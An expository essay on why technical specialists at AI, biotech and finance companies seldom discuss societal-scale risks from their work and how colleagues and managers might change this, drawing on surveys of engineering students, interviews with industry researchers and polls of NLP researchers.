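# How technical specialists in industry can be encouraged to think about large-scale technology risks

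## Who the specialists are and what they are asked to consider

A company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models, synthesises DNA or runs a payment network divides the work among many engineers and researchers. Most of them know one component well and the rest only roughly, and many seldom talk at work about what the whole technology may do to society. Colleagues, managers, professional societies and outside organisers have tried to change this through conversation, shared reading, structured discussion and joint action. Their efforts draw on engineering ethics and the study of how people behave in organisations. Most of the recent evidence comes from AI, but there are older cases from the life sciences and from computing in the nuclear age.

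### Specialists and societal-scale risks

A technical specialist is an engineer or researcher a company employs for their skill in a narrow part of a technology. The term excludes executives and policy staff, whose jobs already require some understanding of the technology as a whole.

A societal-scale risk is a possible harm from a technology that would affect at least a whole society, not only the technology's users and buyers. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of such risks from AI, separates harm to individuals from harm to an entire society. It also counts harm to individuals if it is widespread enough, so the boundary between the two is unclear. The EU's AI Act uses a related term, "systemic risk". Its definition, quoted in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), covers significant effects on the European market, and negative effects on public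 health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, that can spread at scale. The legal term is narrower because it applies only to the most capable general-purpose AI models.

Loss of control over AI systems is one example of a societal-scale risk. Critch and Russell tell a story in which competing firms adopt management software and then automate almost entirely, because firms that keep human staff fall behind. The automated firms come to trade mostly with one another, and by the time it is clear that this arrangement no longer serves people, people depend too heavily on the firms to stop them. Another example is an engineered pathogen, a virus or bacterium that someone has altered to spread or kill more readily. It would infect people who had no connection to the laboratory. A third is the failure of shared infrastructure. In the "flash crash" of 2010, the interaction of trading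 programs from many companies wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, though people were able to reverse the damage afterwards.

Some terrible harms fall outside the definition. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in late 2018 and early 2019, killing 189 and 157 people (Larcker and Tayan, 2024, *Boeing 737 MAX*). The victims were the people on board, and authorities around the world grounded the aircraft. The crashes were a grave failure of product safety, but the harm had no obvious way of spreading to people who did not fly.

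A specialist's daily work can be far removed from questions about large-scale risks. Suppose an engineer at an AI company works on making training runs cheaper. These are the long computations in which a model learns from data, and for a large model they occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. She rewrites the code that moves data between chips so that the chips spend less time waiting, and a run that used to cost ten million dollars now costs eight. The company could keep the two million, train a larger model for the old price, or try something that was too expensive before. In four years on the team, she has never discussed what the cheaper runs are for.

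She has a real-life counterpart among the 27 AI engineers whom Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*. He was an academic researcher who had found a new way to optimise machine-learning models, and he called its possible applications "potentially endless". When the interviewer asked whether any of them would concern him, he could think only of the general ways in which people can abuse any machine learning. Both cases fit Critch and Russell's category "bigger than expected", which covers harm from a technology whose makers did not expect it to have a major impact on society.

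### Microethics and macroethics

*Microethics, Macroethics, and Professional Engineering Societies* (Herkert, 2004) distinguishes microethics, which concerns individual engineers and the internal relations of their profession, from macroethics, which concerns the profession's collective responsibility and society's decisions about technology. If asked about ethics at work, the training-cost engineer might well mention microethical questions, such as whether she reports her savings honestly and credits a colleague for an idea. Macroethical questions about her work include what the cheaper runs make possible and who should have a say in it.

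The difference between microethics and macroethics lies mainly in who has to decide an issue, not in the size of the harm. Herkert lists health and safety under microethics and product liability under macroethics, although both concern people whom a product may injure. An engineer acting alone can refuse a bribe or report a hazard, but cannot decide the rules of liability.

The political philosopher Langdon Winner complained in 1990 that engineering ethics dwelt too much on case studies of individual dilemmas. He argued that engineers had a duty to work out with others which choices a technological society faces, as well as to choose wisely when choices arise. Herkert took up the complaint and agreed that research and teaching had concentrated on the micro side. The habit persists after university. The sociologist Erin Cech uses the phrase "culture of disengagement" for the norms by which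 engineers treat public welfare as outside real engineering work.

Boeing's decision to rely on new flight-control software to prevent stalls in the 737 MAX raised both microethical and macroethical questions. *The Boeing 737 MAX* (Herkert, Borenstein and Miller, 2020) lists several explanations for the aircraft's crashes: design flaws in the software, internal pressure to keep pace with Airbus, Boeing's lack of transparency about the software, and inadequate monitoring by the US aviation regulator. An engineer who suspected a flaw in the software would face microethical questions, such as whether to report it and to whom, and whether to approve a test result she doubts if her manager is in a hurry. The macroethical questions concern the arrangements around her: how closely a regulator should examine a manufacturer's software, what airlines and pilots have a right to know about it, and how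 much commercial rivalry may influence the timetable for a change that affects safety. Even if she were perfectly honest, those questions would remain open. Macroethics covers more than societal-scale risk, since this decision raised macroethical questions even though the crashes were not a societal-scale harm.

Herkert found that engineers' organisations addressed larger, macroethical issues more readily than the ethical problems of individual engineers. Engineering societies had issued positions on sustainable development, while the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) opened an ethics hotline for individual professionals in 1996 and suspended it in 1997, after less than a year. He tentatively suggested that many societies can act together on a macroethical issue and so offset the influence of companies. Larger questions may also be easier to raise within a team, because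 asking where a technology is heading doesn't accuse anyone in the room, as asking who approved a test does.

### Awareness, a considered view and changed conduct

People who want to "get engineers thinking" may want different results. One is awareness, which means that a specialist knows others have raised a risk and sees some connection with her own work. Another is a considered view, a position she can give reasons for after meeting the main arguments, whether or not she ends up worried. A third is changed conduct, such as asking about intended uses in a design review, documenting a limit on what her code is fit for, or moving to another project.

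Awareness of a risk does not reliably change what people do. *A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) surveyed 421 software developers in the San Francisco Bay Area in mid-2024. It found that 78 percent agreed that the makers of technology can unintentionally undermine democratic ideals such as fair elections. The developers were also asked what they would do if they felt pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for instance by building a security feature that could be used to surveil citizens. While 74 percent said they would build it, 26 percent said they would refuse or escalate the matter. Employees of social media firms stood out for both awareness and compliance. Nearly 90 percent of them had seen political or ideological bias enter their firm's algorithms or content, and over half would build the feature without significant objection, a higher share than in other sectors.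 The sample was not random, and answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence of what people would do. Even so, the gap is wide enough that awareness should not be counted as a change in behaviour.

Specialists can be aware of large-scale risks without having a considered view of them. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and received 111 responses, about 16 percent of them from industry. Of the respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. The two statements are compatible, but many respondents knew little about the arguments behind either. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system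 pursue the goals its makers intend. And 58 percent had at most heard of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check.

Field also found that the least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such concepts. This does not establish that familiarity causes concern. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had come through a fellowship in AI safety, and they may well have learned the concepts because they were already concerned about the risk. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about empirical machine learning.

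People who know the subject thoroughly still disagree about it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Yann LeCun's is zero, Geoffrey Hinton's is about 50 percent and Eliezer Yudkowsky's is close to 100. Hinton and LeCun shared a Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on the same family of methods, so ignorance of how the systems work can't explain their disagreement. A specialist who considers the arguments may therefore end up sceptical. The training-cost engineer might conclude that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, or that people will always be able to switch off a system that behaves badly. In Field's survey, 37 percent agreed with the first statement and 35 percent with the second. If she can explain why she believes her conclusion, what the best reply to it is and what evidence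 would change her mind, she holds a considered view, unlike a colleague who is alarmed because of a headline.

Helping specialists reach considered views is different from recruiting them to a cause. A campaign counts the people who adopt its position, so it has some reason to leave out arguments that might put them off. Someone helping colleagues reach their own views has to present those arguments in their strongest form, and has to count it a success when an engineer works through them and decides that the risk is small. This distinction is harder to maintain when the aim includes changing conduct, because anyone who wants a colleague to act in a particular way is to that extent recruiting. It is more honest to admit this at the start than to present a campaign as a reading group. Thinking a risk through may also lead an engineer to drop a precaution that she now finds useless.

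### Whether to start with specialists

Specialists see technical detail early, which is one reason to begin with them even though executives decide more than engineers do and legislators can bind whole industries. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), knowledge of risks tends to stay with the firms that supply the parts of an AI system, most likely because of commercial confidentiality, and does not reach the organisations that use it. An engineer who works on training costs, for example, would know about a sharp fall in the price of a training run well before any regulator did.

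Specialists can also check the details behind a claim, such as a forecast that training costs will halve again or an assurance that operators can always shut a system down. For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people about ethical concerns in their software work and interviewed 21 of them. One interviewee raised a safety problem in a simulation of construction cranes, and his firm investigated at once and traced it to a data-entry error. Another persuaded his managers to give up identifying people from their faces and to build a tool that only checks whether two pictures show the same person. His reasons were ethical, but he told his managers that the team lacked the staff for the harder task, a technical judgement they were in no position to dismiss.

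The claim that specialists are hard to replace needs more caution. One interviewee in the same study believed that his departure had doomed a project because nobody else there could deploy the models, and a contractor heard that his client had cancelled the work after he resigned. But a survey respondent who turned down a contract reported that the company hired someone else. In IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), the software founder Andrew Duca describes growing fear among developers that if they lose a job they may not find another. Being hard to replace protects a few people at particular moments, but it protects an ordinary developer who objects alone less, which is one reason some employees signed joint letters in 2026.

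Leaving the matter to company leadership also has a weakness. *Unmitigated?* (2026) finds no apparent relationship between the AI risks that large companies acknowledge and the risks that experts hold them responsible for addressing.

One argument against starting with specialists is that each sees only part of the system. The engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought it was the job of someone else in the chain of production to address it. One compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment for a customer whose pipes end up as gun barrels. A change of attitude would not fully solve this problem, because some risks are not present in any single component. They arise when technologies from several firms interact, and may not appear until someone uses the system, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* also points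 out. For example, an expert on any one of the trading programs involved in the 2010 crash could have vouched for that program and still not foreseen the crash. Consequences are even harder to foresee when the work is far from a finished product. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) reviews earlier studies and reports that researchers on theoretical or foundational projects often struggle to anticipate diffuse or indirect consequences.

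Specialists also rarely decide what their company builds. In the Bay Area survey, 81 percent of developers said that the personal beliefs of the chief executive or founder influence their products a great deal or a fair amount. Widder and colleagues found that the wider a concern reached, the harder it was to resolve. Managers often welcomed bug reports, but an engineer at a payday lender thought it pointless to object to the business model, since he would in effect have been asking the founders to close the company. Participants volunteered because they had concerns to report, so the study cannot show how common such experiences are. It does suggest that raising a societal-scale risk will usually be more like objecting to the business model than reporting a bug.

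These objections matter more for some questions than for others. The training-cost engineer is among the best people to ask whether a fall in training costs would make a certain kind of model affordable for smaller companies. But she does not decide whether her own company should spend the savings on a larger model, and she may know no more about the consequences of that decision than a colleague in sales. To form a view, she would need to talk to the people who test what the models can do, someone who deals with customers, and whoever sets the training budget.

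## How training and job roles narrow an engineer's attention

The training-cost engineer has spent four years making runs cheaper without once discussing their purpose. She need not be careless for that to happen, because engineering courses teach students what counts as engineering as well as how to do it, and a large company then gives its engineers tasks they can finish without knowing what the results are for.

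### What engineering students learn to leave out

Erin Cech's *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014) examined whether engineering students become more concerned about the public as their education goes on. Cech followed 326 students at four US colleges: the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, Smith College and the Olin College of Engineering. She surveyed them in their first year and again in their third or fourth, and surveyed those who went into engineering jobs once more 18 months after graduation.

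Students rated how important three things were to a successful career: professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, and understanding how people use machines. A fourth measure, which Cech called social consciousness, combined how important it was to them personally to improve society, be active in their community, promote racial understanding and help people in need.

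All four measures fell. *Trained to Disengage?* (Cech, 2010) reports the declines for 245 students from the same project who had started their degrees in 2003. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average importance students gave to understanding how people use machines fell from 4.28 in the first year to 3.55 in the third. Understanding the consequences of technology fell from 4.39 to 3.94, but professional and ethical responsibilities fell only from 4.31 to 4.19. So students kept most of their regard for professional duty, which is close to microethics, and lost more of their interest in how technology is used and what its consequences are. All three averages stayed above the middle of the scale, so students hadn't become indifferent. The social consciousness score fell from 2.90 to 2.72 by the fourth year.

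Cech reports that graduates who took engineering jobs had not regained their interest in public welfare after 18 months, but that is a short time in a career, and this group was smaller than the original sample.

In an interview published by the National Society of Professional Engineers, *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014), Cech holds three beliefs responsible. One is depoliticisation, the belief that engineers can and should keep cultural and political questions out of technical work. Lecturers who hold it remove the context from the problems they set and leave it to an ethics class that may meet once a week for a semester. When Cech was an engineering student, she sometimes asked in class about access and equality, and her professor and classmates found the questions odd.

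She also blames the way engineers separate technical skills from social ones and value the technical ones far more. Her example is a laboratory that was designing facial recognition software to help autistic children learn to read emotions. When high school students visited, several couldn't get it to work, and one of them pointed out that it failed on black people. Everyone in the laboratory was white, and nobody had thought to test the software on people who weren't. A question that engineers would normally class as social would have revealed this technical fault.

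The last of the three is meritocracy, the belief that people succeed through talent and effort and fail for lack of them. An engineer who blames the poor for their poverty has little reason to ask how a design affects them. That belief may explain a lack of interest in inequality, but it is less clear why it would lead anyone to ignore a danger to rich and poor alike, such as an engineered pathogen.

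The three beliefs are Cech's interpretation of the decline. She instead measured how much weight students thought their programmes gave to various subjects. In the 2010 paper, first-year students rated the importance of ethical and social issues to their programme at 2.81 out of 4, against 3.73 for the foundations of mathematics and science. Those who saw more emphasis on ethics, policy and the humanities in their first year tended to score higher on public welfare later. Cech describes this link as causal, but students who already care about such matters may also notice them more in their courses. The link is also weak, since programme emphasis, gender and college together accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in how students' career beliefs changed and about 6 percent for their personal values.

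Cech's study has other limits. Over half of the 326 students attended MIT, and all four colleges recruited them at about the same time. The answers are self-reports, and a student who rates "understanding how people use machines" lower at 21 than at 18 may just have learned what employers ask for. Wilson and Bowen (2025), in *Longitudinal Impact of Engineering Education on Sociopolitical Concern in a University System*, point out that the colleges were mostly white and wealthy. Wilson and Bowen planned to put the same questions to students on five California State University campuses every year from autumn 2025. *Influences and inhibitors* (2025), a paper on science and engineering undergraduates, gives a less stark summary of earlier research than Cech does, in which attitudes to social responsibility stay flat or decline.

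*Disengaging or Disappearing?* raises another possible explanation, that the most socially motivated students leave engineering. Their departure might well make the profession as a whole less concerned. But it can't account for the fall reported in the 2010 paper, because Cech included only students who stayed in engineering and compared each student's later answers with their earlier ones.

It is uncertain whether better teaching would help. Two of the four colleges had unusually innovative programmes, yet their students' beliefs differed little from those at the other two. *Learning to prioritize the public good* (2024), which surveyed a representative sample of practising US engineers, is more hopeful. Engineers who remembered training about public welfare in their engineering classes were more likely to have noticed an ethical issue at work and to have acted on one that concerned them.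 Training elsewhere in college, at work or through professional societies made comparatively little difference, and nearly a third of the engineers said they had never had any. The survey relied on memory, and engineers who care about the subject may remember the lessons better. Even so, employers should not expect much from a compulsory ethics course alone.

### Three months in one laboratory

People can rate public welfare as important on a questionnaire and still never mention it at work. In *Ethics as a rare bird*, Lee, Gans and colleagues (2019) studied how engineers discuss ethics when nobody prompts them, at a university laboratory where about 70 people worked mainly on materials and mechanical engineering. One researcher spent two to three hours a day there in the first week, then visited weekly and attended some scheduled meetings. Over three months she recorded 19 activities, from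 research seminars to spontaneous discussions.

People in the laboratory discussed their work almost every day. One morning, for example, the professor asked a student how his work was going. The student opened a file to show him something, and soon others left their desks to look at the screen and argue about the results. No one raised an ethical issue in any of the conversations the observer heard, even though the researchers counted obligations to society and the environment as ethics.

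The engineers had many chances to discuss the social implications of their work. One team was developing an electronic device that would exchange signals with the human nervous system. The engineers knew they would have to test it on people, and they often discussed how to make doctors understand it, but they did not talk about the tests or about what patients would have to pay. When another group presented an idea for gene editing, it drew many questions, mostly about the technology and its applications, and none about its social implications.

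The researchers then interviewed 15 members of the laboratory, asking each four questions: what are you doing, why, how else could you do it, and who might be affected? In answer to the last question, people named other researchers, funders, companies, consumers and patients. Lee and colleagues report that none of the engineers brought up harms, rights or broad social effects, although their table of answers includes one who mentioned ethical limits on implanting devices in the body. The only interviewee who talked about ethical culture unprompted was a business associate helping to set up a company.

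The researchers got a livelier response with a more direct approach. They surveyed the laboratory on a set of statements. One was that engineers are not responsible for harm because they cannot know all the long-term effects of their designs. The researchers then invited six leading members to discuss the results for an hour. The six talked willingly, and as intensely as they did about technical problems. They argued that engineers see only the information they need for their own part, so responsibility lies with the managers who make the final decisions. They also thought that choosing which company to work for might be the only crucial ethical decision an engineer makes.

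Lee and colleagues concluded that the engineers were not indifferent to ethics but did not recognise occasions to discuss it. This fits what they saw, but they describe their study as a failed research project, and it has obvious gaps. The observer had limited access to two of the work areas and would have missed private conversations. The interview questions come from a form of midstream modulation, in which a visiting researcher questions people repeatedly, usually over about 12 weeks, but Lee and colleagues asked each person the questions only once. The study also took place in a university laboratory rather than a company, though half of the six engineers had worked in industry.

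### Researchers inside companies

Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2025), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, interviewed 25 computing researchers with industry experience, from 12 technology companies, in summer 2023. They identified four factors that affected whether the researchers considered the harm their work might do to society: their relationship with the teams that turn research into products, a culture that puts innovation and speed first, mistaken ideas about what societal impact means, and a lack of procedures and support.

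Many of the researchers believed that their work could affect society only through a product. One, who made graphics software run more efficiently, saw no need to think about the effects of this work because it produced "tools for other researchers" that customers did not use directly. The training-cost engineer could say much the same. Another researcher's team had paid little attention to consequences while its work was mostly theoretical, but when its machine-learning systems went into products, it began to look into what could go wrong. The team members had the same education as before, so any habits engineers acquire at college need not be permanent.

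Even when researchers had a product in mind, they often considered only its existing customers and intended users. Some couldn't find out what would happen to their work. One researcher, who made mobile apps easier for disabled people to use, said that non-disclosure agreements between teams in the same company kept her group from learning whether anyone would adopt its research.

Pressure to release products quickly made it harder for people to act on their concerns. One team wanted to delay an image-analysis program that recognised only two genders until they could address the problem, but a product manager pressed them to release it quickly. Another researcher wrote a paper explaining the limits of his team's AI models, but by the time it appeared, the product team had already built the models into new features to meet a quarterly target. Junior researchers were especially reluctant to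 speak up, partly because they feared how colleagues would react. One who worked on swapping faces in images had thought about misuse, especially by users under 18, but kept it to himself.

All but two of the 25 confused the effects of research on society with the proper conduct of research. When the interviewers asked one researcher how her team had assessed the harm its work might do, she described how it had protected study participants' privacy. After the interviewers explained the difference, she realised her team had been confusing the two in its project meetings. An engineer who makes the same mistake can sincerely report that her team has dealt with ethics when it has never discussed how its technology might affect society.

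Companies often had a routine for thinking about benefits but none for harms. One team held several brainstorming sessions on a project's positive effects and wrote up the results, but discussed possible harms only if someone happened to mention them. Many academic conferences ask authors for a statement about the wider impact of their work, but 16 of the 25 said they started thinking about it only when the paper was nearly due. Deng and colleagues then designed an impact assessment template with the researchers' help.

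The interviews can't establish how common any of this is. The researchers volunteered, and several worked on responsible AI or accessibility, so they had probably thought more about societal impact than most of their colleagues. That makes their widespread confusion about what "societal impact" means more striking. The accounts of careless product teams call for more caution, because they come almost entirely from people outside those teams.

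### How a working day removes the questions

The conditions these researchers described would affect the training-cost engineer on almost any day. Suppose her manager asks her to cut the time that chips spend waiting for data by a tenth. She knows what to measure and can begin at once. Whoever sets the training budget will decide how to spend the savings, a research group will choose what the next model learns, and another team will test the finished model for dangerous abilities. Nobody is hiding this from her, but because the company has divided the work, she can do her part well without asking what the cheaper runs are for.

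On Tuesday she deals with complaints, all from colleagues who want to know why their training runs crashed overnight. If someone asked her whom her work affects, she would name these colleagues, and her answer would be as honest as the graphics researcher's. The designers of the company's chat service at least hear from customers, but the training-cost engineer is so far from the models' users that nothing prompts her to ask who else her work might affect. Closer contact with users would only partly solve this, since a societal-scale risk also threatens people who have never used the product.

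By Wednesday it has occurred to her that the new method might let much smaller companies train powerful models. To find out, she would have to estimate the cost of a run on cheaper chips and talk to two people in other departments, which might take a day. But the next large run starts in three weeks. If her code has a bug that could ruin the run, she has to fix it before then, but her question about smaller companies has no due date. She puts it off until after the launch, but then her manager gives her a new target. One researcher whom Deng and colleagues interviewed described the same habit, saying that people felt the conversation could wait unless a project was about to go into a product.

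At the end of the half-year she summarises her achievements for her promotion review. She can report in one line that she saved two million dollars on each run, and that impresses everybody. A day spent finding out who else could use the method would add nothing to the list and might suggest that she had time to spare. So she stops asking whether the matter deserves her time. The evidence on promotion is less direct than on deadlines, but one researcher told Deng and colleagues that product teams would change their daily practice only because of compliance programmes or the targets the company judges them by.

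These obstacles reinforce one another, which makes it hard for others to tell why an engineer is silent. Her manager might give her a free afternoon when she doesn't know whom to ask, or introduce her to the people who test the models when she has no time to spend with them. If he removes only one obstacle and sees no change, he could easily conclude that she isn't interested.

### Whether review belongs to someone else

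Someone could accept all of this and still see nothing wrong with engineers doing their own jobs well and leaving a project's wider effects to separate reviewers. On this view, nobody could build a large AI model if every engineer first had to work out its effects on the world. Judging those effects takes knowledge of law, economics and security that a specialist in moving data between chips does not have, and her worries might waste the time of people who do. A reviewer can also compare many projects and has no stake in the success of any one of them.

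Deng and colleagues interviewed a computational biologist who thought it unnecessary to worry about bioweapons, because they are hard to build and the government would notice. Another interviewee, a researcher in virtual and augmented reality at a financial technology company, said that its security engineers and lawyers would handle any problems, so his own responsibility was to innovate. Both had thought only of deliberate misuse. Later in the session, as they went through a draft of the impact assessment with their own research in mind, both identified ways people could accidentally misuse that research and agreed that these were worth assessing. They may have agreed out of politeness, and they are only two people. Still, an expert in preventing attacks might not have looked for those accidents.

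Leaving review to others works only if a reviewer exists, hears about the work in time, understands it and can act on the findings. Interviewees described failures at each of these points. Several researchers had no formal process for considering harms. Others learned of the relevant rules too late. The augmented-reality researcher recalled that nobody on his team knew the company's platform policies until they met its compliance staff. A researcher who was preparing to release an image-captioning model found the company's lawyers helpful, but said that the two sides needed a translator. One research group wrote internal guidelines on facial recognition, but a development team that reported to a different manager was free to ignore them, and did. Yet many researchers thought that assessing harm was the product teams' responsibility.

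Some companies were beginning to set up formal reviews, usually when they release research to the public or build it into a product. Such a review would suit a chat service or a published model, but it might never cover the work of the engineer who reduces training costs. Her improvement goes into internal software, which the company never launches, and its most important effect may be on decisions about future models.

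As the case for specialisation holds, an engineer who works on moving data between chips should not decide alone whether a model is safe to build, and she usually lacks the power to do so. But reviewers depend on her to tell them what has changed and what the change makes possible, so she has to know who they are and have some idea of which facts would matter to them.

Each obstacle needs a different kind of help, so the table matches approaches to the causes described above. A match does not prove that an approach works.

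| Obstacle | How it shows | Kind of approach that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Training that treats public welfare as outside engineering | An engineer finds a question about social effects odd or off the subject | A colleague connects the question to a technical decision the engineer is making |
| Confusion between proper conduct and effects on society | Asked about consequences, she describes data privacy or honest reporting | A short reading or a worked example that separates the two |
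| Division of labour | She knows her target but not what the result is for | A structured discussion with people from other teams |
| Distance from users | She names only close colleagues as the people her work affects | A talk by someone from outside the team, or a technomoral scenario about the team's own technology |
| Deadlines | The team postpones the question until after the launch, then forgets it | A fixed time for it early in the project |
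| Promotion criteria | She has a concern but spends no time on it, or keeps it to herself | A manager who counts such work as part of the job, and small steps that several colleagues take together |
| Reliance on a reviewer who may not exist or may hear too late | Each team believes that another is checking | A named reviewer and an agreed way to reach them; joint action by employees if management refuses |

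## Telling silence from disagreement

If the training-cost engineer never mentions large risks, her colleagues can't tell what she thinks about those risks. She may never have heard anyone connect cheap training runs with danger. She may worry about it every week but assume the others would find her odd. Or she may have read the main arguments and found a step she doesn't believe. An introductory article would help if she is unaware of the arguments. If she is already worried, she probably knows most of what it says and would gain more from learning that others share her worry. If she has considered the arguments and disagrees, she may find the article patronising.

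### Questions to ask

A colleague can often find out whether a specialist's silence means disagreement by asking her, as long as his opening question doesn't reveal the answer he hopes for. "Aren't you worried about where this is going?" leads polite people to agree and irritates others. He could instead start with "What have you heard people say could go wrong if training gets much cheaper?", to learn only what she knows. He can then ask whether she has reasons for her view and whether she would give them to the whole team.

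| Question | Answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| What have you heard people say could go wrong if training gets much cheaper? | She mentions only bugs or data privacy | She may be unaware of larger risks |
| Which part of that argument convinces you least? | She names a step, such as the claim that an AI system would resist being switched off | She disagrees for a reason |
| Which part of that argument convinces you least? | "It's all hype" | She may not know the argument, or may not want to discuss it |
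| What would change your mind? | She describes a test result or an event | She holds a considered view |
| Would you bring this up in a team meeting? | "Not here" | She may be worried and expect a bad reception |
| How many of the team would agree with you? | She gives a number far below the real one | She misjudges her colleagues |
| Who ought to look into this? | "The policy people" | She may accept the risk but think it is someone else's job |

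These questions are an untested starting point, and one answer is rarely conclusive. An engineer who shrugs at the opening question may be unaware of the argument or avoiding the subject. If she later corrects a detail in someone else's account of the argument, she already knew it and was avoiding the subject.

It also helps to ask about more than one risk. Field asked the AI experts in his survey to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One named the idea that it comes from rogue AI, and pointed instead to slow damage from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. A colleague who asked this expert only about machines escaping control would have mistaken them for a sceptic.

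### Pluralistic ignorance in a team of ten

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many people privately hold a view and each wrongly believes that few others do. Suppose that seven engineers in a team of ten worry that cheaper training will let careless companies build dangerous models, but none of them has ever mentioned it at work. Because nobody else brings it up, each of the seven concludes that perhaps one other person shares her worry. If each would speak only if she thought that at least half the team agreed with her, all seven will stay quiet, and their continued silence will seem to confirm that few of them are worried.

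In another team of ten, only two people worry and everyone guesses two. Lunch conversation sounds the same, but nobody is mistaken about their colleagues. Or seven people may worry and everyone may know it, but they stay quiet because they are afraid of their director, who has made it plain that he doesn't want to hear about it. Telling that team how many people worry would change nothing.

To recognise pluralistic ignorance, an observer needs to know how common a view is in a group and how common the group's members think it is. The psychologists Prentice and Miller collected both in 1993, in studies of drinking at Princeton that *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarises. They asked 132 undergraduates to rate, on an 11-point scale, their own comfort with campus drinking habits and that of the average student. Students rated themselves as less comfortable than the average student. The pattern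 held among 242 more students when the researchers added questions about friends and varied the order of the questions. Another 94 students gave their views on a ban on beer kegs, and those who misjudged where others stood tended to do less about the issue and to feel more alienated.

Correcting the mistake can change what people do. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), a study of AI agents that briefly reviews the research on people, cites experiments in which learning what others really believed changed behaviour rapidly, including one on gender norms. A manager could try this by asking each member of a team of ten to write down anonymously whether they agree with a statement and how many of the ten they think will agree, and reading out both results. But she can't know beforehand how many of them are worried. If only two are, the poll will show them that they are in a small minority,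 and they may say even less afterwards. In a team of four, the answers also wouldn't really be anonymous.

### What language researchers thought, and thought others thought

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops ways for computers to handle human language. In May and June 2022, respondents agreed or disagreed with a series of statements, then guessed what share of their peers would agree, choosing among five bands such as 40 to 60 percent. The results cover 327 people who had published at least two papers in the field's main venues over the previous three years, about 5 percent of everyone who qualified. Only 22 percent of the 327 worked in industry.

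Four of the statements concerned large effects of AI. Two were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can match people across most intellectual work, though Michael and colleagues let respondents use their own definition. Fifty-eight percent agreed that understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for the field, and 57 percent saw recent progress as a significant step towards AGI. On the other two statements, 73 percent thought automation could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and 36 percent thought it plausible that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

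On the two AGI statements, researchers' guesses about their peers' views split in much the same way as the real answers. Researchers knew that the subject divided them, so the survey gives little support to the idea that a worried majority was hiding its views. Most researchers rejected the statement about catastrophe. A researcher who guessed this correctly could still have underestimated the minority, more than a third, who agreed with it.

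The close match on AGI is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because people who have no idea what their peers think tend to guess near 50 percent, which is nearly right when the true figure is 58 percent. Michael and colleagues mention this tendency as a possible reason for errors elsewhere in the survey, where opinion was more lopsided. In the largest error, respondents guessed on average that 47 percent of their peers believed that larger versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17 percent did. They also guessed that 59 percent would accept that ethics can sometimes conflict with scientific progress, and 74 percent did.

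Respondents also underestimated one another's optimism. Eighty-seven percent said the field's future effect on the world would be good on balance, but the average guess at that share was more than 15 points lower. Confident respondents weren't more accurate. Those who said they were completely confident in their guesses missed by 20.9 points on average, compared with 18.5 for those who were slightly confident. Managers should therefore probably ask their teams what they think, even when they feel sure they know.

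Michael and colleagues think the 36 percent figure understates serious concern, because some respondents said they would have agreed if the comparison had been milder than nuclear war. But a reader of *Survey of NLP Researchers*, an online summary by a member of the team, pointed out that "plausible" might mean a 1 percent chance to one person and "not completely impossible" to another. The figure is therefore not the share of researchers who expected a catastrophe.

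These findings are dated, because respondents answered months before the release of ChatGPT, which, as Field notes, significantly changed how researchers saw progress towards human-level AI. Newer surveys ask AI experts what they think, but seldom what they believe their peers think. An exception is *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), which asked experts what share of citizens would believe in digital minds, meaning computers with experiences of their own, ten years after the first one existed. The experts also predicted their group's median answer. Specialists in AI research and policy guessed 53.9 percent, and the actual median was 57.5. Professional forecasters guessed 57.5 percent, and theirs was 64. Both differences could be due to chance. But these people discuss the subject for a living and the question wasn't about danger, so their accuracy is a poor guide to how well ordinary engineers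 would predict their own team's views.

### Why the subject was unwelcome at lunch

An engineer may also keep quiet about large-scale risks because she has learned that raising them is considered bad manners. In 2022 a former researcher at a large technology company's AI lab recalled that bringing up AGI safety with colleagues was a faux pas, even over lunch, for three reasons. It was distracting, because colleagues had other work to finish and knew that such a deep question could absorb them. It was rude, because it implied that work they all cared about was harmful in ways they had never thought of as their responsibility. It was also low-status, because colleagues associated the topic with an online community whose politics they disliked, and thought that people who worried about AGI cared too little about those who were already suffering.

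The researcher concluded more broadly that most engineers rely on social feedback to decide which moral problems are theirs, and that good arguments make little difference. The same colleagues gladly joined protests about diversity in hiring and unequal pay. Many leading AI researchers had also just signed a letter condemning a programmer who trained a language model on hateful forum posts and then used it to post on the forum. On this account, engineers readily took up moral questions once the people around them treated those questions as part of the job, which had happened with fairness but not with the dangers of AGI.

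This is one person's account of a group that was not working on anything close to AGI, and it doesn't include the colleagues' side. Some of them may have thought the arguments were poor and been too polite to say so. Another participant in the same online discussion found the existing arguments for AI risk not very strong, and suspected that they were popular in certain circles mainly because the people who kept discussing them already believed them.

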